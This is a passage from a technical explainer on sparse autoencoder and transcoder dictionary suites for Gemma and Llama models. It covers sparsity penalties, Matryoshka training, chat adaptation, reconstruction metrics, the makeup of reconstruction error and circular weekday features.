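Google DeepMind says the factor 2/L* makes the quadratic penalty's slope at twice the target roughly match the linear penalty's. In the table, the penalties are both 100λ at that point, but the quadratic slope is four times the linear one. A factor of 1/(2L*) would make the slopes equal. A value of λ that worked for the linear penalty may therefore have a different effect with the quadratic one.

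As printed, the formula applies to one activation at a time. Two tokens with 30 and 70 active latents would each incur a penalty of 16λ, even though their average is 50. This discourages the variation between tokens that JumpReLU otherwise allows. If the formula were applied instead to the average over a batch of these two tokens, the penalty would be zero.

Because the layers share a target, L0 also can't show which layers are more complicated. If 20 latents were enough to describe the activations at one layer, the penalty would still push the dictionary towards 50, and the extra latents might split existing concepts or fit noise.

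### Latents that fire too often

One latent that is active on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to the average L0, the same as 50 latents that are each active on 1%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries had more latents active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs, an earlier design that penalises the sum of the latents' strengths. These frequently active latents tended to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of a 131,072-latent dictionary, or at most 78 latents, but 78 would add at least 7.8 to L0.

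For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind added a second penalty, aimed at high-frequency latents. A latent's frequency is its contribution to the average L0 over a batch, so the straight-through estimator can also provide the gradient for this penalty. A strong version of the penalty eliminated every latent with a frequency above 10%.

Penalizing frequent latents may not improve the dictionary. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objects that these latents might describe something the model represents on most tokens, possibly in several dimensions at once. A penalty would then split it into rarer pieces, which could score better for interpretability while describing the model less accurately.

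*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* supports this objection. Most of the frequent latents in that study came in pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions and were never active together. One would expect this if the model uses a direction in both senses, since a latent's strength can't be negative and each sense needs its own latent. The individual latents changed with the random seed, but the subspace they spanned stayed much the same, so they probably reflect something in the model. Gemma Scope 2 may therefore capture less well whatever Gemma represents almost all the time.

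### Nested dictionaries

Sparsity also creates a problem when one concept implies another. Suppose the name "Lily" activates a feature for female words, along p, and one for the name itself, along q. Let p and q be perpendicular and of length one, so that the activation is p + q. A dictionary with a latent for each feature reconstructs it perfectly with two active latents. But if the second latent's direction is p + q, the first can stay inactive. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty falls from 2λ to λ. The latent for female words then fails to activate on "Lily", a distortion known as feature absorption.

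*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports this example in dictionaries for a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" because a more specific latent fired on it instead.

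Their solution, which Google DeepMind used for Gemma Scope 2, is to put the latents in a fixed order and require the early ones to work without the rest. Training chooses several cut-off points and adds up the squared errors from using only the latents before each one:

loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² over the chosen values of m

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The sparsity rule applies as well. In the example, suppose the first group contains only the latent for female words, and the second group contains both latents.

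| Dictionary | Error, first latent only | Error, both latents | Sparsity penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for p and q | 1 | 0 | 2λ | 1 + 2λ |
| Second latent absorbs "Lily" | 2 | 0 | λ | 2 + λ |

Separate latents now have the lower loss whenever λ is below 1. More generally, the early latents have to be useful on many tokens, so they tend to represent broad concepts, and later ones can add detail. Bussmann and colleagues tried both fixed cut-offs and cut-offs drawn at random for each batch. In a test on synthetic data with a known hierarchy, an ordinary SAE's general latent switched off when a more specific one was active, while the Matryoshka version kept both on. Tests on real dictionaries are needed to show how well this result carries over to language models.

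The method makes reconstruction slightly less accurate. It also doesn't ensure that two training runs, or dictionaries with different sparsity levels, will find the same latents, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

### Skip connections in transcoders

An MLP can have a partly linear effect, such as copying some of its input to its output at half strength. An ordinary transcoder has to use latents for this. Because their strengths can't be negative, it needs two for each direction, and one or the other may be active on nearly every token. A skip transcoder handles the linear part separately:

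ŷ = D f + c + W u

where u is the MLP's input and W is a matrix with no sparsity penalty.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) tested the skip connection on Pythia 160M, a small open model. The researchers set W to zero at the start and trained it along with the rest. The skip connection improved the approximation of the MLP without lowering interpretability scores. Ordinary transcoders sometimes reconstruct less accurately than SAEs, and *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that the skip connection fixes this. Google DeepMind also found that it improved reconstruction in transcoders and CLTs.

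W's contribution has no latents and therefore no labels, which is a disadvantage for an inventory. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* left the interpretation of W to future work. Researchers who want all of the MLP's input-dependent behaviour to pass through latents can use Gemma Scope 2's ordinary transcoders instead.

### Tuning for the model's predictions

Squared error gives equal weight to errors that change the model's predictions and errors that don't. For a few dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind followed ordinary training with a short phase that takes the predictions into account. It inserted the reconstruction into the model and measured the KL divergence, a number that is zero when the model's output probabilities are unchanged and grows as they diverge from the originals. The loss in this phase is

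loss = (MSE + αβ × KL) / (1 + β)

α = MSE / (KL + 0.00000001)

MSE is the reconstruction error, and β is a weight the researcher chooses. The tiny constant prevents division by zero. Training treats α as fixed within each step, although its value changes between steps.

If the MSE is 0.2 and the KL divergence is 0.05, α is 4. Cutting the divergence by 1% then lowers αKL by 0.002, which equals a 1% cut in the MSE. With β at 1, the two improvements count equally. Without α, the balance would depend on the typical sizes of the two errors, which vary between layers.

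This phase should favour latents that affect the model's predictions. It could also make a dictionary a less complete list of what the model represents, since concepts with little influence on those predictions would count for less.

### Adapting the dictionaries to chat

For the first Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained the chat dictionaries on activations from the chat model, but the text was ordinary pretraining text formatted as user messages and included none of the model's own replies. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspected that these dictionaries had missed concepts specific to chat, and compared several alternatives on Gemma 2 9B. They trained new dictionaries from scratch on conversations, fine-tuned existing ones, and fine-tuned others after reinitialising some of the latents to free up space, in case all of them were already in use.

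They judged the dictionaries mainly by how well a classifier could use the latents to detect harmful requests. Training on conversations helped, but they found little systematic difference between the methods. Reinitialising latents had no clear benefit and could lower the interpretability scores, perhaps because the new latents had less time to train. They recommended fine-tuning, the simplest option.

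Google DeepMind trained each chat dictionary in Gemma Scope 2 by starting from a copy of the base dictionary and continuing on chat data. The data consisted of user prompts from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and replies generated by the corresponding Gemma model. Starting from a copy lets researchers compare the two dictionaries latent by latent. But the copied latents already represent other concepts, so a concept that exists only in the chat model has to displace one of these or share its latent. The comparison by Smith and colleagues suggests this isn't a serious problem for detecting harmful requests, but it covered only one kind of task.

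### Dictionaries that span several layers

When several layers each contribute part of a feature, separate dictionaries for each layer can miss the connection. A crosscoder can capture it with one latent that has a direction for each of several layers. In Gemma Scope 2, a latent can't write to layers before the one it reads from, which makes the crosscoders "weakly causal". Without this restriction, a latent could explain an activation at layer 12 using information the model doesn't compute until layer 31.

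A CLT applies the same arrangement to the MLPs. If fₖ stands for the strengths of the latents that read from the MLP input at layer k, the predicted MLP output at layer m is

ŷₘ = D₀→ₘ f₀ + D₁→ₘ f₁ + … + Dₘ→ₘ fₘ + cₘ

In a cross-layer transcoder, one latent that reads at layer 3 can account for matching additions by the MLPs at layers 3, 4 and 5, which would otherwise need three latents. Some versions also have a skip connection from each MLP's input to its output.

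A CLT needs a separate decoder matrix for every pair of reading and writing layers, so an 18-layer CLT has 9.5 times as many decoder matrices as 18 separate transcoders. For 62 layers, the ratio is 31.5. Multiplying all these matrices by full lists of strengths would make the computation grow with the square of the number of layers. But most strengths are zero, and Google DeepMind used software that skips them, which reduced the growth to roughly linear. The matrices still have to be stored, so Google DeepMind split them across many processors.

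It saved more time by starting from trained single-layer dictionaries, which are quicker to train and easier to run in parallel. It took the first latents from each dictionary, which should be the most general because of the Matryoshka ordering. To find near-duplicates in later layers, it took the dot product of each chosen latent's decoder direction with the encoder rows in those layers and excluded the latents with the highest values. This check could miss a feature whose direction changes between layers, since the later latent would respond to a different direction.

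The combined dictionary starts with too many active latents. For example, if the latents selected from each of four layers had 40 active on average, the total would be 160, while the final target is 50 or 150. Google DeepMind therefore set the initial target to the starting total and lowered it over 50,000 steps. In the crosscoder it tracked, the decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting points throughout training, which it takes as a sign that single-layer latents are a good approximation of those a multi-layer dictionary needs. But a crosscoder that starts from single-layer latents is also more likely to end near them, so their agreement is weak evidence that either set of latents matches the model's own features.

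## How much of the model the reconstructions preserve

All three suites were tested by inserting one dictionary at a time into the model and measuring delta loss, the resulting increase in the model's loss. Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma Scope on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens, drawn from the same kind of text as the training data. Google DeepMind tested Gemma Scope 2 on a sample of the same size, and He and colleagues tested Llama Scope on 50 million held-out tokens.

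Both Gemma papers plot delta loss or FVU against L0, with each curve joining dictionaries of one width trained with different sparsity settings. The error falls as more latents become active, so a good dictionary has a low error for its L0. Lieberum and colleagues found that the curves changed smoothly from layer to layer in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with no layer where the method failed.

### Numbers from three layers of Llama

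Zhengfu He and colleagues plot results for four residual-stream dictionaries at each of layers 7, 15 and 23: the suite's narrow and wide TopK dictionaries, and two of the older ReLU type trained for comparison. The table gives the approximate range of the plotted values. Its last column converts delta loss into a change in perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

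| Layer | Explained variance | Delta loss | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.64 to 0.71 | 0.09 to 0.21 | 1.09 to 1.23 |
| 15 | 0.68 to 0.73 | 0.16 to 0.28 | 1.17 to 1.32 |
| 23 | 0.68 to 0.76 | 0.30 to 0.54 | 1.35 to 1.72 |

The suite's wide dictionary at layer 15 has a delta loss of 0.162, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.18. A perplexity of 10, equivalent to uncertainty among 10 equally likely tokens, would rise to nearly 12.

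An average like this can hide large local failures. A rise in loss of 0.162 on every token gives the same average as a rise of 1.62 on one token in ten and none on the rest. In the second case, the model's probability for the correct token falls to a fifth of its original value on the affected tokens. If those tokens share a subject, the dictionary may have missed something specific to it.

Explained variance is slightly higher at layer 23 than at layer 7, but delta loss is about three times as high, so which layer the dictionaries describe better depends on the measure. One possible reason is that He and colleagues don't subtract the mean activation when they calculate explained variance. If the mean makes up more of the activation in later layers, explained variance can rise without the dictionary capturing any more of what varies between tokens.

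For the same reason, explained variance (EV) can't be compared directly with Gemma Scope's FVU. Let m be the squared length of the mean activation divided by the average squared length of the activations. When both scores use averages over the same tokens,

FVU = (1 − EV) / (1 − m)

Converting the Llama dictionaries' explained variance to the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) requires m, the share of the activations' mean squared norm that comes from their mean. An explained variance of 0.73 gives an FVU of 0.27 if m is 0, but 0.54 if m is 0.5. If m is 0.73, the FVU is 1, and the dictionary does no better than predicting the mean every time. Without m, the Llama scores set only a lower limit on FVU.

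### The residual stream and the sublayers

Lieberum and colleagues found consistently higher delta loss on the residual stream than at the attention and MLP outputs, although FVU was roughly the same at all three sites. Google DeepMind reports the same pattern for Gemma Scope 2. He and colleagues seem to disagree. They write that their residual-stream dictionaries generally outperform those at other sites on L0, explained variance and delta loss.

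Their own plots for all 256 dictionaries contradict this for delta loss. For the narrow dictionaries, the scale runs from about 0.05 to 2 on the residual stream, 0.02 to 0.2 at the MLP outputs, and 0.001 to 0.01 at the attention outputs. Even the lowest residual-stream values are several times the highest attention values, as in the Gemma suites.

The other two metrics give the claim some support. Explained variance falls as low as about 0.5 at the MLP outputs and 0.4 for the transcoders, but only to about 0.6 on the residual stream. The TopK dictionaries all have an L0 near 50 by design, so their L0 can't be used to compare sites. The older ReLU dictionaries tended to use fewer latents on the residual stream than on attention and MLP outputs.

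The higher delta loss of residual-stream dictionaries doesn't mean they are worse at their task. One sublayer adds only a small part of the stream, so even a useless reconstruction of an attention output might barely change the loss.

Some researchers adjust for this with a score called loss recovered, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activation to zero:

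loss recovered = 1 − (rise with reconstruction) / (rise with zeros)

If zeroing the residual stream raises the loss by 10 and substituting a reconstruction raises it by 0.2, the dictionary recovers 98% of the loss. If zeroing an attention output raises the loss by 0.02 and substituting a reconstruction raises it by 0.005, the dictionary recovers only 75%, although its delta loss is 40 times smaller. Loss recovered can also make a poor reconstruction look good, because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that a poor reconstruction can still score above 90%.

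Results from another model family suggest that the site also affects how well a dictionary reconstructs activations. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates a suite for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Its dictionaries captured a high fraction of the variance on the residual stream and at the attention outputs, but notably less at the MLP outputs of the middle layers. The paper suggests that those MLPs contain more entangled features but doesn't test this explanation. The low explained variance at Llama's MLP outputs fits this pattern, but Gemma's similar FVU across sites doesn't.

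### Width, transcoders and skip connections

Wider dictionaries reconstruct better at the same L0 in all three suites. For Gemma 3 1B, Google DeepMind found that raising either the width or L0 improved the residual-stream curves without much effect on automated interpretability scores. A wider dictionary can reconstruct better without containing more of the model's features, since a latent for a frequent combination of existing features also lowers the error.

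Lieberum and colleagues found that, at the same L0, their transcoders for Gemma 2 2B raised the loss more than their MLP-output SAEs did. Some gap is unsurprising, because an SAE reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder must predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. But earlier work on GPT-2 Small, a much smaller OpenAI model, had found the opposite.

Lieberum and colleagues list several possible explanations. Transcoders may scale less well to larger models or to newer designs such as Gemma's gated MLPs, which multiply two transformed versions of the input. JumpReLU may help SAEs more than transcoders. The GPT-2 study also used different training methods, and either team could have made an implementation error. The two results alone are not enough to choose between these explanations. For now, a researcher who replaces a Gemma 2 MLP with a transcoder gets a computation that is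 easier to trace but loses more of the model's predictive accuracy than with an SAE.

In Gemma Scope 2, adding a skip connection lowered FVU at a given L0 for both single-layer transcoders and CLTs. Some of that gain comes from the skip connection's linear map, which has no latents. For example, if the linear map alone leaves an FVU of 0.6 and the full transcoder leaves 0.2, the latents account for a drop of 0.4. The total drop of 0.8 would overstate how much of the MLP's behaviour is captured by the latents.

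### Position in the text

Reconstruction error also depends on how much text comes before a token. Lieberum and colleagues measured this for the 131K-wide dictionaries at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The error was close to zero at the start of a sequence and rose quickly over the first few tokens. At the attention output it kept rising, but only very slowly after about 100 tokens. In the residual stream it levelled off more gradually. At the MLP output it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly.

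They suggest that attention contributes more when the context is long, while MLPs mostly process local patterns, such as short phrases. Delta loss was too noisy to show a clear trend, but it also seemed slightly lower over the first few tokens. An average over 1,024 tokens therefore mostly reflects positions with plenty of context, so a dictionary may behave differently on a ten-word prompt.

Llama Scope's training documents were at most 1,024 tokens long. He and colleagues tested the layer-15 dictionaries on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens each from a long-text benchmark. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the squared error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active latents per token (L0) rose from 50 to 55. The increase in error levelled off by the end of the documents, and He and colleagues expect that a little extra training on long texts would reduce it.

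This is a modest loss of accuracy, but the test covered only one layer and didn't measure delta loss. The long documents may also differ from the training text in subject and style, so length may not explain the whole 12%. Gemma Scope's poor results on the multilingual Europarl collection show that the kind of text can matter a great deal.

### From base models to chat models

Lieberum and colleagues generated 1,024 replies with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then reconstructed the activations with two sets of residual-stream dictionaries, one trained on the base model and one on the chat model. Both sets raised the loss only a little, the base dictionaries slightly more than the chat ones. The gap in fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was larger, as would be expected if the base dictionaries miss chat-specific features that have little effect on the next token.

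The small difference in loss is reassuring for anyone who wants to add a monitor without disrupting the model. The gap in FVU is a concern for anyone compiling an inventory of the model's features, because the missing part could include exactly the features that chat training added. The chat dictionaries were also an imperfect standard for comparison, since their training text contained none of the model's own replies, and both sets of dictionaries could have missed the same features.

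He and colleagues ran all 64 of their residual-stream dictionaries on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using about 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They found no significant worsening in L0 or delta loss, except with the two dictionaries at layer 31, the last layer. The wide dictionary at layer 15 raised the loss by 0.090 on the chat model and 0.162 on the base model, which multiplies perplexity by 1.09 and 1.18 respectively.

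The test changed the text as well as the model, so the smaller rise doesn't show that the dictionary fits the chat model better. He and colleagues think the chat tasks are less sensitive to reconstruction errors. A fairer test would run both models on the same conversations and report FVU as well as delta loss.

*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of how safety behaviour and language identity interact inside models, provides an independent check on Gemma Scope. It applied the 16K-wide base dictionaries from all 42 residual-stream layers to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on 500 Wikipedia documents and 200 samples from a mixture of mostly general text and chat logs. It reports high loss recovered, averaged over the layers, on both sets of texts. This supports the finding that the base dictionaries transfer to the chat model, but high loss recovered is easy to achieve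 on the residual stream.

### When the reconstruction beats the original

Delta loss can also be negative. Lieberum and colleagues found that inserting a base dictionary into the chat model sometimes lowered the loss on the user's messages. They attribute this to chat training, which teaches a model to write good replies rather than to predict what users will type, so the unaltered model would not necessarily predict those messages well.

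*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a larger effect with a new dictionary design. With 64 active latents, reconstructions from this design lowered the loss by 0.20, while those from two other designs raised it by 0.10 and 0.11. The paper calls this the "reconstruction-better-than-original effect" and suggests that it had not been reported before, although Lieberum and colleagues had described their case two years earlier.

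A perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged. A delta of −0.20 means that the dictionary changed the activations in a way that improved prediction, perhaps by adding information about common next tokens or removing noise. This is evidence against treating the reconstruction as a faithful copy. A delta of zero can also be misleading, because a rise of 0.3 on half the tokens and a fall of 0.3 on the rest cancel out. The KL divergence between the original and altered predictions is never negative, so differences on separate tokens can't cancel.

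### Why a better curve can mean worse latents

Developers usually prefer the dictionary with the lower error at a given L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that this can favor a dictionary that gets the features wrong. If L0 is lower than the number of features the model typically uses on a token, a dictionary can reduce its error by blending features that tend to occur together.

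A simplified version of the proof uses two perpendicular features, each with strength 1. They appear together on 60% of tokens, and the average token has 1.4 features, but the dictionary can use only one latent per token. The true dictionary has one latent for each feature. In the mixed dictionary, the first latent points halfway between the two features, and the second still matches the second feature.

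| Features present | Share of tokens | Squared error, true dictionary | Squared error, mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 10% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second only | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all tokens | | 0.6 | 0.05 |

Training would choose the mixed dictionary, even though its first latent matches neither feature.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then tested this on synthetic data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. A dictionary trained with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. One trained with an L0 of 5 mixed features together, yet its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary limited to the same L0. Choosing the dictionary with the lower error at that L0 would therefore have rejected the correct one. Training with an L0 of 18 made some latents wrong but left many correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected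 every latent.

The mixing follows the correlations between features. In a smaller experiment with five features, the researchers started a dictionary at the true solution but set its L0 slightly too low, at 1.8 instead of 2, and training moved it away from that solution. When one feature tended to occur with the others, the others' latents each gained a positive component of it, and when it tended not to, the component was negative. Their example is a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of Harry Potter, because the two subjects rarely appear together. A label based on the latent's strongest examples would probably mention only the poetry.

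Nobody knows the true L0 for a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. They averaged the absolute cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) of every pair of decoder directions, because latents that share components of the same features should point in more similar directions. On the synthetic data, this average was lowest at the true L0.

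Dictionaries with 32,768 latents were trained at a range of L0 values on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on over 100 classification tasks, each using only a few latents, peaked at an L0 near 200. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, similarity was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for a variant of TopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU.

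These values are well above the L0 of many dictionaries in the suites. Llama Scope has an L0 of about 50. In Gemma Scope 2, the all-layer sets have targets of 10 and 100, and even the densest single-layer sets have a target of 150. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also expect wider dictionaries to need a higher L0, because they can represent more of the features present on each token. If that holds for these models, the widest dictionaries would be furthest from the right L0.

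The way the suites reached their final L0 is unlikely to fix this. On the synthetic data, a dictionary that started with too many active latents still found the correct features when L0 fell to 11, but one that started with too few couldn't fully recover. Llama Scope and the original Gemma Scope both used the safer order, starting with a weak sparsity constraint and tightening it, but this helps only if the final L0 is high enough.

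The choice of target L0 may matter more for Gemma Scope 2. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU dictionaries on the synthetic data using a recipe from Anthropic, L0 stayed near the true value over a wide range of sparsity penalties. A quadratic penalty around a fixed target works against this by pulling L0 toward the target, even if the true value is different.

The evidence from language models is weaker than that from synthetic data. The researchers tested only a few layers and warn that their similarity measure is better at ruling out a clearly wrong L0 than at finding the best one. For layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200. Classification scores also differed fairly little. At layer 12, the plotted scores lie roughly between 0.78 and 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

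Google DeepMind found that L0 had little effect on automated interpretability scores. This may be only weak further evidence against severe mixing in real dictionaries, because the scores measure whether a label predicts when a latent fires. A latent can fire on the right tokens while its decoder direction includes pieces of several other features, so the scores could leave much of the mixing undetected.

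A dictionary may not have a single correct L0. At layer 12, some latents seemed less mixed with an L0 of 750 than with 200, while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too low for some latents and too high for others. JumpReLU can partly adapt because each latent has its own threshold, which may be why it did better than the TopK variant at high L0.

Lieberum and colleagues estimated how much each active latent contributed to the model's score for the correct next token, then calculated how many equally important latents would give the same spread of contributions. Two latents contributing 90% and 10%, for example, count as about 1.4. As L0 rose, the contributions spread over more latents, most noticeably on the residual stream. A higher L0 might therefore reduce mixing, but it would also give researchers more latents to examine when explaining a prediction.

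## What is in the reconstruction error

Subtracting a dictionary's reconstruction from the true activation leaves an error vector, e = x − x̂. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, model it as a sum of three parts:

e = missing features + dense content + introduced error

Missing features are ordinary directions for which the dictionary has no latent. Rare features are the most likely to be missing, since training favours common ones. Engels and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which how often a particular city, food or chemical element occurred predicted whether a dictionary learned it.

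Dense content is anything too spread out to fit into a few directions, such as random noise. Introduced error comes from the dictionary itself, whose latents may point slightly the wrong way, fire on the wrong tokens or have the wrong strength. This can happen even when every feature is an ordinary direction, as in the synthetic data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a theoretical analysis, finds that an SAE represents a feature more weakly the more other features interfere with it, and that some features vanish entirely, so rarity is not the only reason a feature can be missing.

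A feature that occupies a plane, or a signal present on most tokens, doesn't fit neatly into any of these parts. A dictionary can represent the first only by using many latents for one feature, and the second only by keeping a latent active much of the time.

### Splitting the error with a linear map

Researchers can't observe the three parts separately because they don't know the model's true features. Engels and colleagues therefore split the error into two parts they could measure. They used linear regression to find the matrix B for which Bx, plus a constant, comes closest to e. They call this prediction the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error.

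Missing features should mostly end up in the linear error. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, each giving the strength of one feature, and the dictionary has perfect latents for the first two. The error is the third coordinate, which a matrix can extract exactly from the activation. Introduced error can be mostly nonlinear. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 0.5 and its feature has strengths 0, 0.4 and 2 equally often. The latent misses the feature only at strength 0.4, so the errors are 0, 0.4 and 0. The best straight-line prediction from the feature's strength explains only 11% of their variance.

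Engels and colleagues applied the method to 329 SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They used 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and skipped the first 200 positions, where reconstruction is easier. They fit the regressions on 150,000 of the roughly 247,000 remaining activations and tested them on the rest.

The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary, and typically about half. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the true activations, but the map did more than correct for this. The predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, whereas a correction for length alone would point in nearly the same direction as the activation.

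The error's length was even easier to predict. A linear probe on the activation usually explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, although it did worse in the first and last few layers. Wide dictionaries also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as narrow ones.

### How the two parts change with width

At a fixed L0, wider dictionaries had less linear error, but in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the nonlinear error stayed almost the same. For example, suppose a narrow dictionary has an FVU of 0.30, split evenly between linear and nonlinear error. If a wider one lowers the total to 0.20, the linear part falls from 0.15 to 0.05, while the nonlinear part stays at 0.15 and now makes up three quarters of the error. Raising L0 reduced both parts.

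Engels and colleagues extrapolated these trends to widths that nobody has trained. Their fitted curve for the total error levels off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error, which they interpret as dense content, would remain at any width. The extrapolation comes from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. In four other layers of the two models, the nonlinear error did fall somewhat with width, though those layers had fewer dictionaries to compare.

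It is also uncertain how well the linear and nonlinear errors match the three parts of the model. To test this, the researchers treated an SAE's reconstructions as activations, since they knew every feature in them. They removed some latents and added noise to imitate both dense content and introduced error. Their estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. But when they built the activations from random directions instead, the method wrongly detected nonlinear error even when missing features were the only problem.

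Superposition can cause this mistake. In the earlier example, two features share one dimension, so the network stores h = a − b. Suppose the dictionary has a latent for a but none for b, and each feature has strength 1 on a separate 1% of tokens. The error is then −1 on b's tokens and zero elsewhere. The best linear prediction from h explains only about half of the error's variance, so the method would classify the other half as nonlinear error, even though all of it comes from the missing feature.

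In Gemma's middle layers, however, wider dictionaries did not reduce the nonlinear error, though they should have if it consisted mostly of missing features. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from a 16K-wide dictionary at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the two parts were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the linear error explained about 46% of its variance, and the one trained on the nonlinear error still explained about 41%. Latents for the linear error also scored about five percentage points higher for interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but small.

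The researchers kept the dictionary's directions but replaced the encoder with a slower algorithm that chose the active latents and their strengths separately for each token. This reduced total FVU by only 3% to 5% and barely changed the nonlinear error. Badly chosen strengths are therefore probably not the main cause of the nonlinear error, although the algorithm doesn't guarantee the best possible choice.

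Other dictionaries in the suite contain some of the missing information. Reconstructions from the preceding attention output, MLP output and residual stream each predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error at layer 20, and 6% to 10% of the total error.

### Effects on the model's predictions

Engels and colleagues inserted reconstructions at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, added back either the linear or the nonlinear error, and measured how much of the delta loss disappeared. Each part removed delta loss roughly in proportion to its share of the error's variance, though the linear part may have removed slightly more. Researchers therefore can't dismiss the nonlinear error as harmless noise.

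An earlier study found that reconstruction errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same length. Engels and colleagues recount that follow-up work found no such difference when it compared the errors with changes in the direction from one real activation to another. The model seems sensitive to those directions in general, so the earlier result doesn't show that SAEs cause a special kind of damage.

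*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the split into linear and nonlinear error on Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries trained on clinical text. These dictionaries left a smaller error than Gemma Scope's, and a linear map could predict less of it. This supports the idea that Gemma Scope's linear error includes features a dictionary could learn, presumably medical ones too rare in general text to get their own latents. It is also consistent with Engels and colleagues' view that a harder, nonlinear error remains once a dictionary has learned more of the linear features.

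### Weekdays on a circle

A latent's strength is a single number, so one latent can't describe a feature with two coordinates. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) defines when a feature needs several dimensions. A feature splits into separate features if its coordinates vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or if its parts never occur together, as with breeds of dog. A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes allows either kind of split. A position on a circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two possible values.

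The researchers searched for such features by grouping latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, three groups formed circles for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

The researchers then tested whether models use the circles. They asked 49 questions, such as which day is two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. At the token for the starting day, the researchers moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with the other day's.

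A plane taken from the SAE's latents worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the activations, so the weekday information wasn't lost in the reconstruction error. The dictionary split it across several latents and had no single entry for the circle, so a researcher would have to group those latents to see the whole circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret, and they don't know whether few exist or their search missed them.

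Adding latents can make the reconstruction error for a circular feature arbitrarily small. With n evenly spaced latents and one active at a time, the largest squared error is sin²(π/n) times the squared radius, which is 19% for 7 latents and 0.2% for 70. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also says that a curved feature may need more latents for a finer approximation, but that the curve alone doesn't prove some error must always remain. The drawback is a larger dictionary in which many latents describe one feature.

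Later work suggests that the weekday circle is less continuous than it looks. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations around the circle at a constant speed in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Llama Scope covers. The model's output changed slowly near each weekday and quickly between weekdays. In ordinary web text, weekday activations formed seven clusters with empty space between them.

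Engels, Michaud and colleagues had found that "very late" on a given day moved the activation slightly towards the next day, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times moved it by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts to clock times. Moving the activation along the circle also barely changed the hour the model predicted for an event.

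If weekdays are seven separate states, seven latents could cover all of them, and an inventory of latents would omit only their circular order. A continuous feature would be a much bigger problem for the inventory. The tests covered only weekdays, and a model may represent quantities such as size or probability continuously.

### Latents that fire on many tokens

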